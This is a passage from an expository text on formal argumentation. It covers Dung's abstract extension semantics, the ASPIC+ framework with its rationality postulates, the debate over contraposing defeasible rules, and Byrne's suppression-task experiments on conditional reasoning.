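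Every stable extension is preferred, and every preferred extension is complete. In the chain of three arguments, all the definitions give {a, c}. Dung proved that they agree whenever there is no endless sequence in which each argument is attacked by the next. For a finite framework, this condition holds exactly when the graph has no cycles. Three graphs with cycles show how the definitions differ.

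| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b attack each other | ∅ | {a}, {b} | {a}, {b} |
| a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d | ∅ | {a, d}, {b, d} | {a, d}, {b, d} |
| a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a | ∅ | ∅ | none |

The Nixon diamond is an instance of the first graph, with one argument that Nixon is a pacifist and one that he is not. Each argument defends itself by attacking the other. The grounded extension is empty because it is built by applying F repeatedly from the empty set, and both arguments are attacked. With preferred extensions, bold and cautious reasoners reach the same conclusions as in default logic.

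In the second graph the cautious reasoner gets more from the preferred extensions than from the grounded one. Suppose that a courier has to decide what to do with a parcel:

- a: A flood has closed the road, and there was no crash.
- b: A crash has closed the road, and there was no flood.
- c: Dana is driving home early today, so her flat will not be empty at six.
- d: Dana's flat is normally empty at six, so the parcel should go to the neighbour.

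Whichever report is right, the road is closed and c fails, so d is in both preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}. The grounded extension leaves d undecided, which seems too cautious if we are sure that one of the reports is true. But if each report is a reason to distrust the other, both may be wrong and the road may be open. The preferred extensions don't allow for this possibility, because they must be maximal, which rules out the empty set, and so each contains a or b. Which answer is better depends on facts about the reports that the graph does not contain.

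In the third graph no single argument can defend itself. For example, a attacks b, but c attacks a. The only admissible set is the empty set, which is not stable because it attacks nothing. Dung used a problem about pairing people off to argue against the view, held by some researchers, that a knowledge base with no stable extension must contain a mistake. Two of five people love each other, and the other three form a circle in which each loves the next. No pair from the circle is stable, because one partner would rather be with the person left over, who would rather have a partner than nobody. The corresponding framework has no stable extension, but its one preferred extension pairs the two who love each other and leaves the other three single. Dung thought that any fault lay in the situation, not in the description of it.

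A finite framework with no cycles of odd length has at least one stable extension, because it follows from a theorem of Dung's that all its preferred extensions are stable. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (Skiba, Rienstra and colleagues, 2025) describes a later alternative, the semi-stable extension. This is a complete extension for which the set of accepted arguments and the arguments they attack is as large as possible. Every finite framework has at least one semi-stable extension, and if it has any stable extensions, the two kinds coincide.

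An argument that attacks itself is an odd cycle of length one. Skiba and colleagues give the example of a murder suspect, Alex, who has an alibi. A witness claims to have seen Alex at the scene but turns out to be unreliable. They represent the case with an argument for guilt, an alibi argument that attacks it, and a witness argument that attacks both the alibi and itself. The empty set is again the only admissible set, so the unreliable witness still blocks the alibi. Dung noticed the same difficulty in 1995 and left it for later work. We could avoid it by representing the case differently, with the witness argument attacked by a separate argument that the witness is unreliable. Nothing attacks this new argument, so the grounded extension contains it and the alibi.

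Even when the extensions are clear, bold and cautious acceptance can be too crude to help with a decision. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who can start treatment X, start treatment Y or wait for more data. The framework has three stable extensions, one for each option, and no argument is in all three, so a bold reasoner accepts every option and a cautious one accepts none. The paper proposes counting the arguments on which two extensions differ. The extensions for X and Y differ on six arguments, but each differs from the extension for waiting on only four, because waiting shares one reason with each treatment.

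### Default logic and logic programs as argumentation

Dung supported his theory by showing that existing systems are special cases of it. To translate a theory in Reiter's default logic, he takes an argument to be a pair (K, k), where k is a sentence derivable from the facts and defaults, and K is the set of justifications that the derivation relies on. One argument attacks another if its conclusion contradicts one of the other's justifications. Dung proved that the conclusions of the arguments in any stable extension of this framework form a Reiter extension, and that every Reiter extension arises in this way.

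In the student example, the default yields the argument ({she studies late}, she studies late). Once we learn that the library is closed and that this rules out studying there, we also have the argument (∅, she does not study late), which attacks the first. The second argument relies on no justifications, so nothing can attack it.

The translation also shows why default logic has no extension for the dinner party of Ann, Bob and Carl. Each friend's default assumes that one of the others stays away, so Bob's argument attacks Ann's, Carl's attacks Bob's and Ann's attacks Carl's, forming a cycle of three. Dung thought that preferred extensions treat such cases better. His example is a theory with the single fact q and the self-defeating default "if it is consistent that not-p, conclude p". This theory has no Reiter extension, so a reasoner cannot conclude even q, which is unrelated to the default.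 The preferred extension still supports q.

Logic programs work similarly. An argument for a statement is a derivation together with the "not" conditions it relies on, and for every statement k there is also an argument that simply assumes "not k". An argument attacks any argument that assumes the opposite of its conclusion. One example is the program that concludes that the student studies late if she has an essay and nothing is abnormal. At first there is no argument that something is abnormal, so nothing attacks the argument that she studies late. That argument attacks the assumption that she does not. Adding the fact that the library is closed creates an argument that something is abnormal. This new argument attacks the argument that she studies late and so reinstates the assumption that she does not. The program's answer changes because these three arguments form the same chain as c,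 b and a.

Under this translation, the stable models of a program correspond to stable extensions. The grounded extension corresponds to the program's well-founded model, a more cautious reading that leaves some statements undecided. Dung also showed that the translation works in the other direction. A program can evaluate any framework with two rules and a list of the attacks:

- x is accepted if x is not defeated.
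- x is defeated if some y attacks x and y is accepted.

The philosopher John Pollock decided which arguments to accept by working through a series of levels. All arguments are in at level 0, and an argument is in at each later level if no argument in at the previous level attacks it. In the chain, the levels are {a, b, c}, {c}, {a, c}, and then {a, c} at every later level. Pollock accepts the arguments that are in at every level from some point onwards. Dung proved that these are the members of the grounded extension, provided that each argument has finitely many attackers. When two arguments attack each other, the levels alternate between containing both and containing neither, so Pollock's procedure accepts neither.

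These theorems show that several systems that look very different settle conflicts between arguments by the same method and differ in how they build the arguments. The translation unifies the systems but does not improve them. Default logic restated as argumentation has the same extensions, so a cautious reasoner can still lose a belief after learning something already believed, as in the example of Dana and Eli. Dung's theorems do not cover the conditional logics of Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. The theorems also do not make the systems easier to use, since Dung proved that for some logic programs no algorithm can always decide whether a given pair is an argument.

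Dung wanted to explain human argumentation, and he accepted that only "relevant and convincing examples", not a formal proof, could show his theory to be correct. The theory's match with default logic supports it only if default logic already gives sensible answers.

### How hard the questions are

A computer can find the grounded extension in polynomial time, because it needs at most n useful steps and only has to check the list of attacks at each one. Preferred and stable extensions are harder to compute with. Paul Dunne reviews the main results in a 2022 talk printed in *Computational Models of Argument*. Deciding whether some admissible set contains a given argument is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether a framework has a stable extension. Every admissible set is part of a preferred extension, so bold acceptance under preferred semantics is the same as the first problem. Cautious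 acceptance under preferred semantics is complete for a class one level above NP.

The proof of NP-completeness uses a translation by Dimopoulos and Torres from the problem of whether a logical formula can be true. For the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or y)", the construction as described by Fichte and colleagues has one argument for the whole formula, one for each of the two clauses, and one each for x, not-x, y and not-y. The clause arguments attack the formula argument. Each of x, not-x, y and not-y attacks the clauses in which it appears, and opposites attack each other. To defend the formula argument, a set must attack every clause argument without containing a pair of opposites, so it describes a way of making the formula true. Here y attacks both clause arguments, so the set containing y and the formula argument is admissible. A fast method for bold acceptance would therefore give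 a fast method for every problem in NP.

Many programs for argumentation use the reverse translation. A set is stable if it contains exactly the arguments that it does not attack, so a stable extension is a solution to a list of statements of the form "x is in if and only if none of its attackers is in". For the cycle of three, the statements are "a if and only if not c", "b if and only if not a" and "c if and only if not b". These imply that a is in if and only if it is not, so there is no solution. General-purpose satisfiability solvers, which decide whether a formula can be true, handle large lists of this kind very well.

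The most recent International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) took place in 2025, and Wallner announced the final results in *ICCMA 2025* in February 2026. The main track used 322 frameworks, each with at least 100 arguments. A program had 20 minutes of computing time per question, and any question it did not answer in time counted as 40 minutes (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*). The table gives the best average scores for six tasks, taken from ICCMA's *Results and Data*.

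| Task | Best program | Average score (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the argument in some preferred extension? | μ-toksia | 88.2 |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | μ-toksia | 127.2 |
| Is it in some stable extension? | Fudge | 72.9 |
| Is it in every stable extension? | Fudge | 103.2 |
| Find a preferred extension | Fudge | 97.7 |
| Find a stable extension, if there is one | Scallop | 99.0 |

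μ-toksia averaged 88 seconds, so it ran out of time on fewer than 4 per cent of the frameworks, even if it answered all the others instantly. The question about every preferred extension belongs to a harder class in theory, but the best score on it is less than one and a half times as high. The organisers dropped the grounded extension from the competition in 2021.

Another track suits non-monotonic reasoning better because its argumentation frameworks change between questions. Scallop beat μ-toksia, the only other entrant, on three of the four tasks. The fourth task was to decide whether an argument belongs to every preferred extension, and the two programs gave conflicting answers for one framework.

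The results provide little information about everyday arguments. Most of the frameworks came from programs that generate random graphs or translate problems such as planning into argumentation. In a separate track for arguments built from rules and assumptions, one set of test cases imitated a real application, and the organisers describe them as computationally simple for the competition's tasks.

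Rules can also generate infinitely many arguments. Xu and Luo (2026), in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, consider infinite frameworks in which each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them. In these frameworks, a program can eventually confirm that an argument is in the grounded extension, but no program can always confirm that an argument is outside it. For preferred extensions, a program can eventually confirm that an argument is in none of them, but no program can always confirm that it is in at least one.

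### What an arrow leaves out

An attack graph shows that one argument counts against another, but not why. Dunne regards this as a strength, because the theory then does not have to cover how people build their arguments or whether those arguments are sound. Critics reply that the reason for an attack can affect which arguments we should accept.

The 25-year retrospective unintentionally provides an example. It describes several debates with four arguments each and gives them all the same graph, in which A and B attack each other, C and D attack each other, and C attacks B. In a medical debate, A is for one drug because of the guidelines, and B is for another because of a recent trial. C is the claim that the trial has too little evidence, and D is the claim that other experts think the evidence is sufficient. It makes sense that the attack between C and B goes only one way, because C is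 an objection to B's evidence and B contains no objection to C.

In the debate about vegetarianism, B is the argument that we should not adopt a vegetarian diet because it can cause health problems, and C is the argument that we should not eat animals because they have rights. Their conclusions are opposite, so B seems to attack C as much as C attacks B. Adding the missing arrow from B to C does not change the extensions when all four arguments are present, but it does when D is removed. With only the arrow from C to B, the only preferred extension is then {A, C}, whereas with arrows both ways {B} is also a preferred extension. To decide which graph is right, we have to look at the internal structure of the arguments. Systems that build arguments from rules derive the arrows from this structure.

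According to the retrospective, some later frameworks keep Dung's abstract approach but add a relation of support alongside attack. In the medical debate, D could then support B directly, whereas in Dung's framework it can help B only by attacking C.

Liao (2026), in *Subargument Argumentation Frameworks*, adds a relation that shows which arguments are parts of others. Suppose that a notice is the only evidence for two arguments:

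- p: The notice lists the library as closed, so it is closed.
- q: The library is closed, so the student will work at home.

Since p is part of q, an argument that the notice is a forgery attacks p directly and q only through p. An ordinary attack graph has arrows from the forgery argument to both p and q. The graph would look the same if q were a separate argument, for example that the café is closed because the notice also lists it as closed.

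In Liao's framework, a set defends an argument only if it answers the attacks on all of the argument's parts, and an admissible set that contains an argument must also contain its parts. Liao proves that converting such a framework into an ordinary attack graph, by drawing an arrow to every argument that contains an attacked part, preserves its extensions. The conversion loses the information about parts, and different frameworks can produce the same graph.

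The loss matters when new arguments arrive. Suppose the notice turns out to be genuine, but a librarian phones to say that the library has opened after all. This attacks p. If p is part of q, then q fails as well, but the argument about the café is unaffected. The old attack graph doesn't show which arguments contain p, so someone would have to go back to the arguments themselves to know where to draw the new arrows.

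## Building arguments from conditionals and argument schemes

Structured argumentation represents the contents of each argument, so a program can compute the attacks between arguments. According to *Computational Models of Argument*, Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* (1987) gave the first systematic formal account of how to evaluate arguments by their internal structure and their counterarguments. ASPIC+, the main general framework of this kind, combines Pollock's way of building arguments with Dung's way of evaluating them. It grew out of a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, describe it as a framework for specifying systems, not a system itself. Users choose the rules, the premises and a ranking, and the framework's definitions then determine which arguments exist and which attack which.

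### Rules, premises and trees

ASPIC+ has two kinds of rules. A strict rule, p → q, has no exceptions, as in "if John is in Holland Park, he is in London". A defeasible rule, p ⇒ q, creates only a presumption in favour of q, and most everyday conditionals become defeasible rules. The double arrow marks a step that a reasoner may take when building an argument, whereas in System P it stood for a claim about the most normal situations.

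Premises also come in two kinds. Nobody can attack an axiom, which the user treats as certain, but anyone can attack an ordinary premise. Arguments then grow in two ways:

1. Every premise is an argument for itself.
2. If a rule leads from the conclusions of some existing arguments to a statement q, those arguments and the rule together form an argument for q.

The resulting argument is a tree, with premises as its leaves and the conclusion at its root. Suppose we saw John in Holland Park this morning. We infer that he was there by a defeasible rule about eyesight, and then that he was in London by the strict rule that anyone in Holland Park is in London. This tree contains two smaller arguments, one for what we saw and one for his being in the park. According to *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (2025), the rules in the most widely used version of ASPIC+ resemble those of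 a logic program.

### Three kinds of attack

An argument undermines another if it contradicts one of its ordinary premises. It rebuts another if it contradicts the conclusion of a defeasible step. It undercuts another if its conclusion is that a defeasible rule used in the other does not apply in the case at hand. ASPIC+ names defeasible rules so that an argument can have the conclusion "rule d does not apply".

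Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting, and Caminada and Amgoud (2007) illustrate the difference with a coloured object in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*. John says that the object looks red, which is a reason to conclude that it is red. Suzy says that it looks blue, which rebuts this argument by supporting the opposite conclusion. Learning that a red lamp is shining on the object undercuts the argument instead. The lamp is no reason to think that the object isn't red, since red objects also look red under red light, but John's report is no longer a reason to think that it is.

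ASPIC+ does not permit attacks on strict steps. If Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam that morning, we may doubt that John was in London, but we cannot doubt this while accepting that he was in Holland Park. Jan's argument therefore attacks the claim about the park and every larger argument that contains it, including the one about London.

### The library case

The student with an essay needs four defeasible rules.

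- Essay rule: she has an essay ⇒ she will study late in the library.
- Report rule: a report says that the library is closed ⇒ the library is closed.
- Exception rule: the library is closed ⇒ the essay rule does not apply.
- Notice rule: a notice says that the library is open late ⇒ the library is not closed.

We rank the notice rule above the report rule, perhaps because the library itself put up the notice. To keep the example short, we treat it as certain that she has an essay and that the report and the notice exist, though either may be wrong. This gives us seven arguments.

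| Argument | Built from | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Premise | She has an essay |
| A2 | A1 and the essay rule | She will study late in the library |
| B1 | Premise | A report says that the library is closed |
| B2 | B1 and the report rule | The library is closed |
| B3 | B2 and the exception rule | The essay rule does not apply |
| C1 | Premise | A notice says that the library is open late |
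| C2 | C1 and the notice rule | The library is not closed |

The grounded extension changes as the information arrives.

| Information | Successful attacks | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | None | A1, A2 |
| Essay and report | B3 undercuts A2 | A1, B1, B2, B3 |
| Essay, report and notice | B3 undercuts A2; C2 rebuts B2 and so also B3 | A1, A2, B1, C1, C2 |

At the second stage we have no acceptable argument that she will be in the library, and none that she won't. The logic program for the same story concluded that she would not study late, because it treats whatever it cannot prove as false. To get that conclusion here, we would have to add a fifth rule that if the library is closed, she does not study there.

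At the third stage, B2 and C2 contradict and therefore attack each other. Only C2's attack succeeds, because its rule has the higher rank. This attack also defeats B3, which contains B2, and so reinstates A2. B1 remains in the extension because the report exists even if it is wrong.

If we ranked the report and the notice equally, both attacks would succeed and there would be two preferred extensions, one in which the library is closed and one in which she studies there. A cautious reasoner would then reach neither conclusion. If we ranked the report higher, the notice would change nothing. ASPIC+ does not determine which ranking is right.

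### How rankings decide attacks

Rebutting and undermining succeed unless the argument under attack ranks strictly above the attacker. Undercutting succeeds whatever the ranking, and the library case suggests why. Suppose the student is so reliable that the essay rule ranks above everything else, and we replace the exception rule with "the library is closed ⇒ she will not study there". The two arguments would rebut each other, the essay argument would win, and we would conclude that she is studying in a closed library. Her reliability is a good reason to expect her there only when the library is open, and we can express this with an undercutting attack.

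The comparison must also take place at the point where the arguments conflict. C2 attacks B3 by contradicting B2, so ASPIC+ compares C2 with B2. If we instead compared C2 with the whole of B3, judged by its last rule, and the exception rule ranked highest, C2 would defeat B2 but not B3. We would then accept that the essay rule does not apply because the library is closed, while rejecting the claim that the library is closed.

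Users usually rank rules and premises, not whole arguments, so ASPIC+ needs a way to derive a ranking of arguments from those rankings. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) names last link and weakest link as two of the most popular principles for doing this. The last-link principle compares only the final defeasible rules of two arguments, while the weakest-link principle compares the weakest elements anywhere in them, including their ordinary premises.

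Modgil and Prakken use two examples to show that neither the last-link nor the weakest-link principle is always better. In the first, a professor is snoring in the university library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and the library may refuse access to people who misbehave, but it may not refuse access to professors. Suppose that the rule about refusing access ranks highest, the rule about professors second and the rule about snoring lowest, and that we are less sure that he is snoring than that he is a professor. Under the last-link principle, the library may refuse him access. Under the weakest-link principle it may not, because the argument against him depends on the low-ranked rule about snoring.

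In the second example, someone born in Scotland is probably Scottish, and Scottish people probably like whisky, but she loves fitness, and fitness lovers probably do not like whisky. The premises and rules have the same ranks as before, so by the last-link principle she likes whisky, and by the weakest-link principle she does not. Here the weakest link seems better, since any doubt about whether she is Scottish should weaken the conclusion about whisky. In the professor example, Modgil and Prakken report an argument for the last link, which is that the conflict is between two legal rules about access, and the rule that defines snoring as misbehaviour has no bearing on it. This suggests using the last link for legal and other norms and the weakest link for reasoning about facts.

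### Argument schemes and their questions

The rules so far concern particular subjects, such as libraries or whisky, but a defeasible rule can also express a general pattern of argument. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno collected such patterns in their 2008 book *Argumentation Schemes*. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing arguments that use it. The scheme for argument from expert opinion is:

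- E is an expert in a field that includes A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- So, presumably, A is true.

In ASPIC+, the scheme for argument from expert opinion becomes a defeasible rule, and each of its critical questions points to a possible counterargument. Modgil and Prakken work this out for a related scheme about people in a position to know something, and the same method can apply to expert opinion. For example, if an engineer says that a footbridge is safe, the rule supports the conclusion that it is safe unless a counterargument defeats it.

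| Critical question | An answer that makes trouble | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| How credible is she as an expert? | Her last two assessments were badly wrong | Undercuts the step to "it is safe" |
| Is she an expert in the right field? | She works on drains, not bridges | Undermines the first premise |
| What exactly did she assert? | She said only that it was safe last year | Undermines the second premise |
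| Is she personally trustworthy? | The bridge's builder is paying her | Undercuts the step |
| Do other experts agree? | A second bridge engineer says it is unsafe | Rebuts the conclusion |
| What is her evidence? | She has never inspected it | Undercuts the step |

The second engineer's argument uses the same scheme, so the same six questions apply to it. If the two engineers rank equally, the grounded extension contains neither conclusion. But the discovery that the first engineer never saw the bridge defeats her argument however eminent she is.

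In this treatment, asking a question has no effect until somebody backs it with an argument. In real debates, asking "What is her evidence?" can be enough to oblige the other side to answer. A designer can imitate this by adding "she has inspected the bridge" to the scheme as a third premise, which must be supported before anyone can build the argument. The designer has to decide for each question which side must produce evidence.

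Several schemes can combine in a single argument. In Modgil and Prakken's example, Bob testifies that he remembers seeing John in Holland Park on the morning of a robbery there. We can use one scheme to infer from his testimony that he does remember this, a second to infer from the memory that he saw John, and a third to infer from the sighting that John was there. Pollock had earlier proposed rules of the second and third kinds in his theory of knowledge. However, Bob has since seen John's picture in newspaper reports of the robbery, which can distort a memory. This undercuts the second step but leaves intact the claim that Bob sincerely remembers seeing John.

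Jan's testimony that John was in Amsterdam uses the same three schemes. Jan is a friend of John, who is a suspect, so there is reason to doubt Jan's honesty, which undercuts the first step. Neither testimony is accepted, so the system draws no conclusion about where John was. A graph of unanalysed arguments could give the same answer, but it would not show that better evidence about Bob's memory would restore his argument, while restoring Jan's would take evidence of his honesty.

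### Married John

A system can follow all these definitions and still accept conclusions that cannot be true together. Caminada and Amgoud found such a case in ASPIC, the system from which ASPIC+ developed. In their example, John wears what looks like a wedding ring, so he is presumably married. He often goes out late with his friends, so he is presumably a bachelor. Under two strict rules, he has a wife if he is married and does not if he is a bachelor.

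The arguments for "he has a wife" and "he has no wife" attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither. But the program does not treat "he is married" and "he is a bachelor" as contradictory, so nothing attacks the arguments for these statements and it accepts both. A user who applied their own two strict rules to this output would get a contradiction.

Caminada and Amgoud proposed three requirements that should rule out such results:

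- Closure: whenever a system accepts everything on the left of a strict rule, it also accepts what is on the right.
- Direct consistency: it never accepts both a statement and its negation.
- Indirect consistency: no contradiction follows by strict rules from what it accepts.

In John's case, the original ASPIC system meets the second requirement but not the first or third. Any system that meets the first two also meets the third.

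Their repair has two parts. The first is to add the contrapositive of every strict rule. "If he is married, he has a wife" gives "if he has no wife, he is not married", and "if he is a bachelor, he has no wife" gives "if he has a wife, he is not a bachelor". Each argument can now be extended to attack the other's defeasible conclusion. The ring leads to "married", then "has a wife", then "not a bachelor". Going out late leads to "bachelor", then "has no wife", then "not married". The grounded extension then contains only the facts that John wears the ring and goes out late, which seems right.

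This is not enough for preferred extensions, because the original system also allows attacks on conclusions that come from strict steps. The argument for "married" can attack the argument for "not married", and the argument for "bachelor" can attack the argument for "not a bachelor". The arguments for "married" and "bachelor" can therefore defend themselves together, so a preferred extension contains both. The second part of the repair is to allow rebutting only on conclusions whose last step is defeasible. This gives two preferred extensions, one in which John is married and has a wife and one in which he is a bachelor and does not.

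ASPIC+ adopts this restriction. Modgil and Prakken prove that every complete extension meets the requirements if the user includes the reversed strict rules, the axioms are consistent and the ranking is reasonable. A reasonable ranking places arguments that are certain above all others, and does not let strict steps make an argument stronger or weaker. The last-link and weakest-link rankings are both reasonable.

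Under the restriction, some natural replies do not count as attacks. Suppose someone argues that John is out every night, so he is a bachelor, so he has no wife. A natural reply is that he wears a ring, so he is married, so he does have a wife. In ASPIC+, this reply does not attack the first argument until the speaker adds "so he is not a bachelor". A variant called ASPIC- removes the restriction. *ABDA-NL* (2026) presents a tool based on this variant for exploring such arguments in ordinary language, and cites an experiment that found the variant closer to how people evaluate arguments. But Cramer and Friese (2026) point out in *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* that ASPIC- meets the three requirements only under grounded semantics, and only with further assumptions about the rules and the ranking.

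Two more requirements, non-interference and crash-resistance, are meant to stop a conflict about one subject from affecting conclusions about another. This can happen when the strict rules include all of classical logic, in which a contradiction entails everything. For example, the arguments that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not then combine into an argument that Tweety does not fly. Under grounded semantics, that argument keeps us from concluding that Tweety flies.

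Cramer and Friese propose a system that meets all five requirements under a version of preferred semantics, with undercutting and without the restriction on rebutting. It records which sets of arguments together entail which others, so if an entailed conclusion is not accepted, that counts against the arguments that entail it. For example, not accepting "he has a wife" counts against "he is married". Cramer and Friese also report that an earlier system with the same aim can violate closure, and that one of its proofs overlooked strict rules with no antecedents.

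### Two other systems

Assumption-based argumentation, which Andrei Bondarenko and colleagues set out in 1997, has only strict rules, and all uncertainty lies in the assumptions that arguments use. Every assumption has a contrary, and an argument attacks another by concluding the contrary of one of its assumptions, so every attack is a kind of undermining. The library case needs the rules "she studies late if she has an essay and nothing unusual is going on" and "the library is closed if it is reported closed and the report is right". "The library is closed" is the contrary of the first assumption. We can make "the library is open" the contrary of the second and let the notice imply it, which gives the notice priority without a ranking. Modgil and Prakken show that the approach is a special case of ASPIC+. Without reversed rules it has the same problem as the married John example: if assumption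 a leads to p, and assumption b to not-p, neither argument attacks the other and the system accepts both. Dung and Phan Minh Thang showed in 2014 that, leaving preferences aside, defeasible rules can always be translated into assumptions. Modgil and Prakken reply in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation* that defeasible rules are still useful, just as propositional logic is no better with a single connective, even though one is enough to define the rest.

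Defeasible logic programming, which Alejandro García and Guillermo Simari presented in 2004, has strict and defeasible rules but a broader idea of contradiction. As Caminada and Amgoud describe it, two arguments conflict if strict rules lead from their conclusions to an inconsistency, so "married" and "bachelor" conflict without reversed rules. But the test compares only two arguments at a time, and Caminada and Amgoud give a case in which that is not enough. In a simpler case of the same kind, three reports say that Ann, Ben and Cat each left in a particular car. The car certainly has only two seats, and under a strict rule, if all three left in it, it has more than two. Any two of the reports are compatible, so no argument conflicts with another, and the system accepts that all three left in the car. In ASPIC+, the reversed rules include "if Ann and Ben left in the car and it has only two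 seats, Cat did not", which allows an attack on the third report.

### May a defeasible rule be reversed?

Contraposing a strict rule is fairly uncontroversial, because a rule without exceptions excludes the case in which p is true and q is false. Researchers disagree about whether "if p, normally q" supports "if not-q, normally not-p". ASPIC+ includes the contrapositive of a defeasible rule only if the user adds it. Without it, modus tollens is unavailable for defeasible conditionals, so someone who learns that the student is not in the library cannot infer that she has no essay to write.

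The usual counterexample to reversal is that men normally do not have beards, but people with beards are not normally women. If 200 of a town's 1,000 men have beards and none of its 1,000 women do, 80 per cent of the men have no beard, but everyone with a beard is a man. A high probability of q given p therefore does not guarantee a high probability of not-p given not-q. Modgil and Prakken's own example is a fire alarm that seldom gives false alarms but may still be the only alarm in the building that ever does.

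In *On the Issue of Contraposition of Defeasible Rules* (2008), Caminada replies that these examples depend on background knowledge. We reject the conclusion about beards because we know that women do not have them. Principles that most researchers accept have similar counterexamples. If birds fly and Tuxes are birds, it seems to follow that Tuxes fly, until we remember that Tux is the penguin in the Linux logo. Researchers usually let specific information block such an inference, and Caminada thinks they should treat reversal the same way. He notes that the maximum-entropy approach does so. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects reversal outright, but designers must still choose whether a system reverses rules by default, with exceptions such as women and beards supplied by hand, or reverses only the rules that someone has marked as safe.

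Caminada also observes that in these examples p counts against q, since men usually lack beards in spite of being men. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2025), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, build a logic on the related idea that a defeasible inference gives a reason for its conclusion. The inference "Sophie is French; therefore, she can read French" seems no better or worse than its contrapositive, "Sophie cannot read French; therefore, she is not French". They argue that a reason for q is a reason against not-q, and that if p counts against not-q, then not-q counts against p. Being a man is no reason for lacking a beard, so on their account the beard example contains no inference to contrapose.

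Their view has a price, because, as Kraus and colleagues proved, adding reversal to System P would also allow strengthening the antecedent. The trouble comes from right weakening, used here in step 3:

1. Start with p ⇒ q.
2. Reverse it: not-q ⇒ not-p.
3. Weaken the conclusion: not-q ⇒ (not-p or not-r).
4. Reverse again: (p and r) ⇒ q.

Crupi and colleagues avoid this result by rejecting step 3, because they think p can be a reason for q without being a reason for "q or r". That is plausible if ⇒ means "is a reason for", but much less plausible if ⇒ describes what we should believe, since anyone who believes that Sophie can read French should also believe that she can read French or Welsh. The two sides are partly describing different relations. In ASPIC+, a user can add reversed rules without getting this result, because an argument for q from p and r remains open to attack.

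Caminada also compares two cases with the same form. In the first, a firm ordered goods three months ago, so they have probably arrived. If they have arrived, there should be a customs declaration. The customs system has no record of one, so there probably isn't one. It is reasonable to reverse the second rule here and suspect that the goods have not arrived. In the second case, a professor snores in the library. Snoring is misbehaviour, and the library may remove people who misbehave, but it is not allowed to remove professors. Reversing the second rule would give an argument that the professor did not misbehave, which is absurd. If the regulations also fine people ten euros for misbehaviour, he should still pay.

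Caminada explains the difference by what the rules do. The rules about the goods describe a world that exists independently of them, so a failed prediction is evidence that an earlier step was wrong. Library regulations partly create the facts they mention. Snoring counts as misbehaviour because the regulations make it so, and the professor's immunity from removal is not evidence for or against that. The choice between last link and weakest link depended on much the same distinction, so a designer has to know which kind of rule a conditional expresses before settling either question.

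Modgil and Prakken deny that reversal is deductively valid but accept that it can be reasonable as a defeasible step. For example, police may conclude that a suspect was presumably not at the scene because they would have found his DNA if he had been, and they did not find it. A general rule of this kind can be added to ASPIC+, but Modgil and Prakken regard it as an open problem how to do so while respecting what is known about conditionals from other non-monotonic logics.

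The library conditional describes what a student does, so by Caminada's test it should be reversible. If we do not know whether she has an essay and a friend tells us that she is not in the library, the reversed rule supports the conclusion that she has no essay. But if the library is closed, her absence is not evidence about whether she has an essay. The exception rule in our example blocks only the original essay rule, so the reversed rule needs its own exception.

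## Experiments on how people withdraw conditional inferences

Byrne's library experiment covered all four conditional inferences. She divided college students into three groups, and everyone read that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. One group read no other conditional. The second group also read "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library". This supplies an alternative condition, since having a textbook to read is enough for her to study there, even without an essay to write. The third group also read "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", which supplies an additional condition that must hold as well.

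Participants then learned one more fact and chose what necessarily followed. Those who learned that she had an essay could answer that she would be studying there late, that she would not, or that she "may or may not" do so. The options for the other inferences had the same form. Dietz Saldanha and Kakas (2020) list all twelve results in *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task*. The table shows the percentage of each group that drew each inference.

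| Conditionals | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 96 | 92 | 71 | 46 |
| Essay and textbook | 96 | 96 | 13 | 4 |
| Essay and open library | 38 | 33 | 54 | 63 |

Mentioning the textbook did not reduce the two valid inferences but almost eliminated the two invalid ones. Mentioning the library's hours cut both valid inferences by nearly 60 percentage points, while one invalid inference fell by 17 points and the other rose by 17. Psychologists call such a drop in inferences suppression.

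Rumain, Connell and Braine showed in 1983 that alternative conditions suppress the invalid inferences, which suggested that people have no mental rule for drawing them. Byrne later concluded that "valid inferences are suppressed in the same way as fallacious inferences" (quoted in *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*, 2023). If suppression shows that people lack a rule for an inference, then they also lack one for modus ponens.

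Byrne's participants read all their premises before answering, and the 96 and 38 per cent come from different people, so nobody in the experiment withdrew a conclusion. It is reasonable to infer from the comparison that many of the first group would have changed their answer on reading about the library's hours. Byrne's figure of 92 per cent for modus tollens from a single conditional is also unusually high. In the earlier studies that Cariani and Rips cite, between 41 and 81 per cent of people drew the inference.

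### Other scenarios and other ways of answering

Neth and Beller (1999), in *How Knowledge Interferes with Reasoning*, repeated the test with 50 volunteers in Freiburg and 15 scenarios. In one scenario the main conditional was "If she has enough money, she buys herself a dress", the alternative condition was that she has a credit card, and the additional condition was that the shops are open. These percentages combine all the scenarios.

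| Conditionals | Modus ponens | Modus tollens | Affirming the consequent | Denying the antecedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93 | 75 | 58 | 62 |
| With an alternative condition | 93 | 78 | 16 | 14 |
| With an additional condition | 64 | 47 | 50 | 47 |

The pattern resembles Byrne's, but an additional condition reduced the valid inferences by only about 29 points, half as much as in Byrne's study. It also slightly reduced both invalid inferences, whereas Byrne found a rise in denying the antecedent.

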